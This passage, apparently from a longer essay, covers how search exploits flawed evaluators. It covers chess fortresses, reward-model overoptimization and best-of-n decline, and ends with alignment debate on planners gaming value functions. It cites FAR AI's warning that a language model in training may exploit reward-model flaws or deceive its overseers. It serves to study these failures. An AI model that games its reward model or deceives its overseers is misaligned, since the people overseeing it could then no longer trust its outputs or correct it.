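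There appears to be no published score for this position from Stockfish 18 or 19, or from a current version of Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 handles fortresses better, but they give no figures.

### Why a deeper search may not help

A search 34 plies deep covers 17 moves by each side. At the end of every sensible line, Black still has the extra queen, rooks and bishops, so the evaluator gives all these positions almost the same score. Minimax returns one of those scores, and averaging them gives nearly the same result. The search finds an exact draw only if it reaches the fifty-move limit, which is 100 plies away, or a repeated position, which Black can avoid by rearranging the bishops.

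The Penrose Institute said that the three bishops force a search too large for all the computers on Earth. That is true only if the program treats every sequence of moves separately, even though many sequences lead to the same position. If White's king stays on light squares and neither side captures anything, the king has 25 squares available and the bishops share 26, which allows at most 65,000 arrangements. A program written to look for a blockade could check them all almost instantly.

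There are at most 8,125 arrangements with two bishops and only 650 with one. Engines store positions they have already searched, so they can look much further ahead when there are few different positions. This probably explains why Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds when ChessBase removed all but one bishop, but not within a reasonable time when two were left.

In a real game the draw may be even further away, because every capture or pawn move restarts the 50-move count. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress in a losing position against Stockfish. Stockfish scored the position at +7 in its own favour after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, but the game was a draw.

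Monroe and Chalmers gave the same position to their largest network, a transformer similar to the one Leela had used. Without any search, the network estimated a 76% chance of a draw and gave the only drawing move a prior of 93%. A better evaluator therefore corrected an error that had remained after a search of billions of positions.

### When a wrong score leads to a wrong move

A wrong score does no harm if the engine plays the right move anyway. In *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, Friedel (2017) reports that engines playing White in the Penrose position score it as losing but easily hold the draw. He contrasts this with a study in which White is far behind and must give up a bishop to draw. White then advances four pawns in turn, each giving check, and a fifth pawn completes the blockade. Engines of the time rejected the sacrifice and lost.

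The side with more material can make the opposite mistake. In a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai, Black deliberately left the queen where a knight could take it. White took it, and play continued as follows:

1. White's knight captures the queen on b6, and Black's c-pawn recaptures.
2. White advances a pawn to h4 to open a path for the queen, and Black captures it.
3. White's queen moves to d2, heading for h3, but Black pushes the captured pawn's replacement to h3 first.
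4. White captures on h3, and Black's last h-pawn advances to h4 and closes the position.

After taking Black's queen, White has a queen against a bishop but cannot break through. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) reports that every leading engine of the time also took the queen. White could instead have won by bringing the king and knight to attack the pawn on a5.

Here the engine's own search exploits the evaluator's error. The engine chooses the capture because the evaluator overrates the positions that follow, and this turns a win into a draw. A deeper search helps only if it reaches far enough to distinguish the blocked position from a winning one.

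### Scores that stay flat

Guid and Bratko suggest treating a score that doesn't rise with search depth as a warning that the position may be a fortress. In a winning position, the score usually rises as the engine searches deeper and finds ways to win more material or approach checkmate. In a fortress, the score stays nearly the same, and several moves often share it. In the final Petrosian–Hazai position, the engine Rybka put White ahead by 6.74 to 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies.

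The idea was tested by running Rybka and Houdini on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual. In every case the score became almost constant beyond some depth. But the test included no comparable set of won positions, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly classify a won position as a fortress.

Guid and Bratko's own examples show that false alarms are possible. When an older version of Rybka searched four or more plies without finding checkmate, it gave every won position with king and rook against king the same score, 4.92, so the scores did not favor moves that made progress. At 10 plies, it failed to win 19 of 100 games that began 16 moves from checkmate. It won every game from a set of random positions when it searched only two plies, because the scores still differed at that depth. Later versions did not have this problem.

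In another position, the scores of the leading moves stayed flat although White could win by sacrificing two pawns. Rybka didn't recommend the first sacrifice even at 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice came first at 17 plies. They therefore advise that when the leading moves' scores stop rising, the engine examine every legal move to a moderate depth and look for one whose score is still increasing.

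The chess grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who worked on IBM's Deep Blue, proposed a similar test to a colleague years before the Penrose puzzle appeared. Friedel quotes him as suspecting that programmers were uninterested in such a rare problem, or lazy. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a discussion among engine programmers, Muller suggests first doing a quick check for whether several pieces have no legal moves, and running a slower test only if they do.

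*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out, however, that fortresses are fairly rare, so a method that recognises more of them may add too little strength to pass the tests for inclusion in Stockfish.

### Nakamura's win over Rybka

People have long tried to beat engines by closing the position and playing slowly, so that calculation matters less than long-term planning. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura was especially good at this. In *More on computers and humans*, Mackenzie (2008) relays a reader's account of online games in which Nakamura sacrificed material for a blockade and drew by the fifty-move rule. Even a draw raised his rating, because the computer was rated 300 points higher.

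In 2008 Nakamura went further and beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game with three minutes per player. Copeland explains in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* that Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns blocked the whole board, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was now well ahead in material, but rooks need open lines and there were none.

As the fifty-move limit approached, Rybka made the serious mistake of advancing a pawn to avoid the draw. Its search had presumably reached the draw by then and scored it as zero, while the evaluator still rated the positions after the pawn move as better for Rybka. Rybka then ran very short of time and missed a chance to set up a fortress of its own. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of the remaining pawns to bishops as a joke, and gave checkmate on move 271.

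The time limit makes this game weak evidence about deep search, but Rybka also had trouble with closed positions in slower play. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* describes a game in which grandmaster Vadim Milov started a pawn ahead. The position closed early, and Rybka made aimless moves while Milov prepared a winning attack.

Such successes became rarer as engines improved. Nakamura later drew with Mittens, a chess bot, by similar methods. But *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that in 2025 he lost 14–2 in blitz games to a version of Leela tuned to start without one of its knights. McShane doesn't say whether Nakamura tried to close the positions, but the result suggests that it has become hard for even a top player to survive long enough to build a fortress.

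Engines can still build fortresses against one another. McShane describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish's score indicated that it was almost certain to win. Leela gave up its queen to set up a blockade, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match.

### A team of AlphaZero players

If one engine misjudges a position, another that has learned a different style may evaluate it correctly. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Diversifying AI* by training ten AlphaZero players within a single network, with an extra input to select the player. Nine players received rewards both for winning and for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The main player trained only to win.

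To solve a puzzle, each player runs its own search, and a rule then selects one player. The rule picks the player with the lowest estimate among those close to the highest, because always taking the highest would favour overestimates. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved after 100 million simulations per search. The "any player" column counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of the ten players solved it, which can't be determined without knowing the answer. Stockfish had 20 minutes per move.

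| Puzzle set | Puzzles | AlphaZero | Main player | Team with rule | Any player | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose and other blocked positions | 53 | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| Challenge | 15 | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Lichess | 560 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 |

The team solved more puzzles than AlphaZero in every set, but for different reasons. On the Talkchess puzzles, collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, most of the gain came from choosing among the players. On the Penrose set, the main player alone did as well as the team did with the rule, so the benefit came from training alongside varied teammates, or from chance. Five percentage points on that set is about three positions, and Zahavy and colleagues were able to do only one training run at this scale.

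The team also used ten searches where AlphaZero used one, so the researchers tested whether variety itself helped. They gave the main player of a smaller team several attempts at the Lichess puzzles with different random seeds, and the varied team still solved more than that player did.

More time helped Stockfish on the Penrose set, where a puzzle counts as solved if the engine's final evaluation is close to the correct result. Stockfish 15 solved 42% with two minutes per move and 57% with 20 minutes. Crystal, a version of Stockfish that includes fortress detection, solved 54% and 58%, so the detection helped more at the shorter time limit.

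### Training on the difficult positions

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a smaller version of AlphaZero with half its games starting from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. Its success rate on the Penrose set rose from 4% to 96%. The network and search could evidently evaluate fortresses correctly, but ordinary self-play had not trained them to do so.

The engine's training carried over to similar positions but far less to different ones. After training on 36 positions, it solved 15 of the other 17, some of which were variations on the training positions. When Penrose's original puzzle and all its variations were removed from training, it solved only 2 of those 17. Similarly, training on rings of stones taught KataGo to handle familiar attacks, but it still lost to new ones.

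### Searching for contradictory evaluations

Collections of hard puzzles cover only engine errors that somebody has already noticed. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for new errors by comparing evaluations that should agree. For example, rotating a board without pawns or castling rights should not change the score, and neither should playing the only legal move. If an engine scores two such positions very differently, at least one score must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

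With 400 visits per position, Leela's evaluations were usually consistent. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1, in about 0.09% of 200,000 artificial positions. In a position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

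Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those that produced the largest contradictions. When the engine used 1,600 visits, the algorithm found up to nine times as many contradictions as random sampling.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applied similar tests to language models that evaluate chess positions. Depending on the model, 13% to 41% of the pairs that should have matched got scores more than three pawns apart. The study used Stockfish searches to depth 12 as its reference, but a search to depth 18 found forced checkmates in some positions where the depth-12 search had found none.

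Consistency tests are less suited to finding fortresses, because an engine that scores a drawn position as +7 may give the mirrored position the same wrong score.

### Why there is no known equivalent of the Go attack

KataGo's adversary wins by capturing a ring of stones. A player in a chess fortress is usually behind in material and cannot win, so the engine typically loses half a point by misjudging the position. It loses more only if it takes risks to avoid the draw, as Rybka did, or if it needs to build a fortress itself and misses the chance.

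Other long-term errors can lose an engine the game. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela trapped one of Stockfish's rooks by advancing a pawn. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions per move, but its score turned negative only several moves later, and it lost. However, this was a single game between two top engines, not a strategy that anyone can repeat at will.

No published adversary is known to reliably beat a top chess engine. Fluri and colleagues cite several attacks on Go engines but none on chess engines. This is only modest evidence that chess engines are safer, because finding the Go attack took a great deal of computing and nobody seems to have published a comparable attempt against Stockfish or Leela. The genetic algorithm shows that a deliberate search can find more errors in chess too, but it could place the pieces freely. An adversary would have to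 reach such a position from the start of a game without losing first.

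## What carries over to learned reward models

A reward model is an evaluator for text. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that it learns to give a higher score to the answer people preferred. They can then have a language model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train the language model to write answers that score highly. Either way, they select strongly for high scores from an imperfect evaluator, as a game engine does. But a reward model lacks most of the protections that a value network has in chess or Go.

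### How the settings compare

The table also includes a third case, in which a program checks mathematical proofs.

| | Chess and Go | Answers scored by a reward model | Proofs checked by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator predicts | The result under the rules | People's judgments | Whether an attempt will lead to a valid proof |
| Exact scores within the search | At finished games | None | At finished proofs |
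| Opponent who punishes overrated choices | Yes | No | No |
| Retraining on what search selects | Throughout self-play | Only with new judgments | Possible, with exact labels |
| Simulation of consequences | Exact | Exact for the text, not for its effects | Exact |

When a value network overrates a position, the game eventually ends and the result exposes the error, but no rule determines whether an answer to a question was good. People also make mistakes when they judge answers, so an answer can score highly by persuading them instead of being right.

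When a game search reaches the end of a game, the exact result also corrects the network's estimates. A search over answers can reach a finished answer, but the score still comes from the reward model. A larger search therefore finds higher-scoring answers without gaining new information about their quality. The drafting program that Segan and colleagues studied had the same limitation.

When a reward model scores a language model's answers, choosing the highest-scoring one favours overrated answers, and no opponent's replies offset this bias.

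A reward model repeats its errors until developers correct them. They can imitate the way self-play corrects a value network by asking people to judge the answers the reward model rates most highly, but this is slow and expensive.

Exact simulation carries over best. When a search adds a sentence to an answer, the resulting text is known exactly. But predicting what will happen if somebody follows the advice, or if an AI agent carries out the plan, requires a learned model of the world, with the kinds of error that MuZero's learned rules have.

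### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n, the simplest form of search, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a larger n makes a strong answer more likely, but may also make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human judgments, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's preferences, and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As the selection became stronger, those scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores for the selected answers rose and then fell. The same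 pattern in a game engine would indicate that the search was exploiting the value network's errors.

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by how far it shifts the distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n this is

K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of K, the gain in the gold score is

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

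The gain is largest at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, where K is four times as large. Because K grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n reaches that point very slowly. If the gain peaked at 100 answers, the formula implies that it would fall to zero at about 5 million.

Training against the reward model can move the language model much further from where it started, because each training step builds on the previous one. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with this kind of training. They also point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain a fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of error was involved, such as extremal error.

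### How preference data limit the search

Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of data more precisely. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score.

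They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model:

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the braces limits the gain when selection is weak, and the second when data are scarce. If p is 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the second limit by about 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

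The experiments fit this slow growth well, although the gold scores did not follow the normal distribution that the proof assumes. For the smallest reward models, a logarithm fit almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), stronger selection can't raise the limit and may do harm. Since K is about log n − 1 for large n, the number of answers worth comparing can grow at most roughly in proportion to the relevant data. KataGo gets stronger with more search and no new training data, because its search can find facts about the position that the network missed. Best-of-n can only use what the reward model learned about quality from the comparisons it was trained on.

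### Where best-of-n makes answers worse

Declines are uncommon at the budgets people often use. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models on five tasks with answers that a program can check, including mathematics, science questions and programming. They had 32 answers to each prompt. Of the 65 combinations of model and task, only six had a top eighth of answers, by score, that was worse than average. All six involved writing short programs. The decline was statistically clear in these four:

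| Reward model | Best number of answers | Fall in correct programs by 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

For the last three, picking an answer at random would have been better than using the reward model. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

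On two sets of mathematics problems with 256 answers each, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given the question and answer in the usual format. One model, Tulu, lost 6 points between 4 answers and 256 when given only the answer. Most of that loss disappeared when Tulu received the usual format with the question masked, so the unfamiliar format may have caused much of the loss.

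Whether best-of-n gets worse as n grows depends on how well the reward model ranks the highest-scoring answers. With 64 answers, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, which barely affect the model's average accuracy. Suppose half of all answers are good, and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for good answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for bad ones. A good answer then outscores a bad one 67% of the time, and best-of-2 picks a good answer 59% of the time. But among scores above 4, bad answers outnumber good ones by about 17 to 1, so best-of-n will nearly always pick a bad answer if n is large enough.

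Gui and colleagues proved that more answers never hurt if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. If very large errors are common enough, the benefit eventually disappears. If errors are largest for bad answers, as in the example, the result can be worse than a random choice. They also warn that you can't tell from a curve still rising at 32 answers what happens at 1,000.

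### Search guided by scores for each step

Best-of-n scores only finished answers, while other methods score unfinished ones to decide which to continue. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) reviews many of these methods, from beam search to tree searches that can return to an earlier step.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested beam search on mathematics problems. At each step, a language model writes eight continuations of every partial solution, a scorer ranks them all, and the program keeps only the best. One type of scorer, like a value network, estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, while the other judges whether the steps so far are correct.

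The researchers compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes complete solutions independently. They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was right. The table shows beam search's lead in percentage points for one language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Problem difficulty | Value scorer, 1 solution | Value scorer, 32 solutions | Step scorer, 1 solution | Step scorer, 32 solutions |
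|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did better than repeated sampling when it produced a single solution and worse when it produced 32. With the value scorer on these problems, repeated sampling was already ahead at 4 solutions. With the step scorer on an easier set of problems, it was ahead by the time the number of solutions reached 16.

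These figures make search look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Repeated sampling gets credit if any of the 32 solutions is correct, but a user without an answer key still has to identify the correct one. Search also mostly kept solving more problems as the number of solutions grew, though it improved more slowly than sampling did. The clearest sign of harm came when the researchers kept eight solutions at each step and increased the number of candidates to choose from. This did not help, and sometimes search solved fewer problems.

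In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value scorer, the search had at some step discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. Beam search can't return to a discarded partial solution, but MCTS keeps every move in its tree and can revisit one that looked bad at first. So part of the difference from game engines is the search method. But MCTS also needs information that corrects its early value estimates, and in games this comes from captures, checkmates and finished games further down the tree.

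### DeepSeek's attempt to follow AlphaZero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to train a language model the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero. DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, and used MCTS with a pre-trained value model to search for solutions. It then trained both models on those solutions and repeated the process.

The method did not scale. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so the researchers limited how far the search could expand each position, and the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a value model that judged individual steps well. Because that model guided every step of the search, its weakness kept the cycle from improving.

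The exploitation argument predicts neither of these problems. DeepSeek reports that the value model was too hard to improve, but not that the search found answers the value model overrated, and it gives no measurements for this experiment. It also says that MCTS can improve a model's answers during inference when paired with a pre-trained value model, and that its own failure doesn't prove the approach unworkable.

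DeepSeek observed exploitation when it trained a model against a learned reward model for helpfulness. The reward rose while the model's results on competitive programming problems fell. The company therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage. For reasoning tasks, it used rules that compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran programs on test cases. With these checks and no tree search, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

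Later work combined tree search with checkable answers. *DeepSearch* (2025) used MCTS in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 63% on mathematics benchmarks, then the best result for its size, and its training took less than a fifth of the computing time of extended training without search. *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the search from Gumbel AlphaZero to write solutions in chunks, and also reported substantial gains. It proved that selecting by exact values improves the expected result, and that a weaker guarantee holds if the errors in those values have a known bound. Tree search can evidently help to train a language model, at least when a reliable check decides which answers to reward.

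### Search with an exact checker

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. A search over proofs can use it to determine whether a finished proof is valid, just as a chess search can use the rules to determine the result of a finished game. A learned evaluator can still choose which steps to try, and its errors can waste time or cause the search to miss a proof, but they can't make the checker accept an invalid one.

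The difference from a fallible scorer grows with the difficulty of the problem. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses best-of-n with a scorer that only accepts or rejects. If a share p of the attempts is correct, and the scorer accepts every correct attempt and a share α of the wrong ones, the chance of ending up with a correct attempt is

[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] · p/q, where q = p + (1 − p)α.

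Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct.

| Attempts | Exact checker | Scorer that accepts 5% of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2% |

With the fallible scorer, success levels off because 98% of the attempts it accepts are wrong. A larger search doesn't reduce success, since a scorer that only accepts or rejects has no extreme scores to find.

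An exact checker verifies only the statement it is given. If a mathematician writes the formal statement incorrectly, the search may prove something other than the intended theorem. Test cases are a weaker check, because a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer answers. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled prompts to decide whether a reward model needed a limit on the number of answers compared, and the other half to test that limit. Compared with always using 32 answers, this method raised the share of correct answers by 0.9 percentage points on average, and by 9 points in the six combinations where the top-ranked answers were worse than average. A softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-ranked answer did about as well.

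Limiting the number of answers to choose from usually sacrifices little reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows, for a model with normally distributed rewards, that even a perfect choice among n answers gains at most √(2 log n) standard deviations. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises this maximum only from 3.0 to 4.3. The paper also gives a theoretical argument for pessimistic selection, which lowers the scores of answers that the reward model is less certain about. Like the penalties for learned world models, this helps only where the model is uncertain about the answers it scores wrongly.

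Developers who train a language model against a reward model often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't raise the peak gold score, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Staying close to familiar answers can also rule out good ones, as the ban on rare teams did in the drafting study.

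### Whether a planner will exploit its own value function

Alignment researchers disagree about what these results imply for more capable AI agents. One side argues that an agent's planner acts as an adversary inside the agent, which its value function has to withstand. In this argument, a model predicts the outcomes of actions, the value function scores those outcomes, and the planner searches for actions with high-scoring outcomes. If the value function rates real diamonds correctly but rates a cheap imitation even higher, a planner good enough to find the imitation will choose it, because it works only with the scores.

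Others reply that this describes one kind of design, in which the agent compares a huge range of plans and takes the highest-scoring one. They expect a capable agent to consider only a few plans, suggested by habits it learned while making real diamonds, and to use its planner to make diamonds rather than to raise its own score. They compare this to generating pictures with a program trained on photographs of faces. The picture that a face detector scores highest out of 10,000 will still look like a face, whereas adjusting each pixel to raise the detector's score may produce meaningless noise. The first side answers that an agent able to invent new plans can also come across the imitation, especially in situations unlike its training.

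Stockfish searches without a learned prior, so it is close to the planner in the first argument, yet more search makes it stronger. A powerful planner with an imperfect value function therefore doesn't always choose badly. But Stockfish can check attractive moves because it has the exact rules, considers the opponent's replies and can reach finished games in its search. The evidence from games supports the first argument when the search has no reliable way to check an attractive option, as with MuZero's shallow search without a prior and the *Doom* agent that trained inside a learned model.

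A larger model also may not be better at exploiting a reward model. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. But they compared only two sizes, both small by current standards, which is too few to settle the question.

The second argument fits the results with learned rules, where search worked better when it followed a prior, but with exact rules, engines improved when they followed the prior less closely. Best-of-n resembles the example of the faces because every candidate comes from the language model's ordinary output. It usually helps, as the argument predicts. But with three reward models, choosing between just two answers already made programs worse, so drawing familiar candidates is not always enough.

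Games can't test the claim that an agent would choose how to use its planner, because an engine's search follows fixed rules and the engine doesn't choose what to plan for.

In a finite game with exact results, MCTS approaches perfect play as its tree grows, so errors in the value network eventually stop affecting its choice of move. Some commentators see this as another reason for optimism. But this can take far more search than is practical, and KataGo has chosen losing moves even after a billion visits. With a reward model, a larger search approaches the answer with the highest score, whether or not that answer is good.

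### Training against a fixed evaluator

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concentrates on training. It rates the risk of exploitation as high both when a model learns from a reward model's scores and when AI systems help people judge a model's work. It rates imitation of human examples as low-to-medium risk because the model has little to gain from a high score, but notes that imitation reaches only about human ability. These ratings are the organisation's own judgments, and the paper cites the attack on KataGo to support them.

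The attack is better evidence for the warning than KataGo's own search is. A language model in training is much like KataGo's adversary, which played a fixed network repeatedly and kept whatever worked. The adversary had a harder task, because it learned from real wins and had to get KataGo into a losing position through legal moves, whereas a language model is rewarded as soon as it writes something the reward model overrates. But the adversary needed a great deal of training, so a short training run may end before a language model finds a serious flaw.

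FAR AI suggests that people can reduce the risk by correcting the reward model during training, but warns that the language model may find new flaws faster than they can respond, or learn to deceive them too. Attempts to repair KataGo give some reason for this concern. KataGo quickly learned to beat each known adversary, but new ones still beat it, even though every game could be scored correctly from the rules of Go without human feedback.
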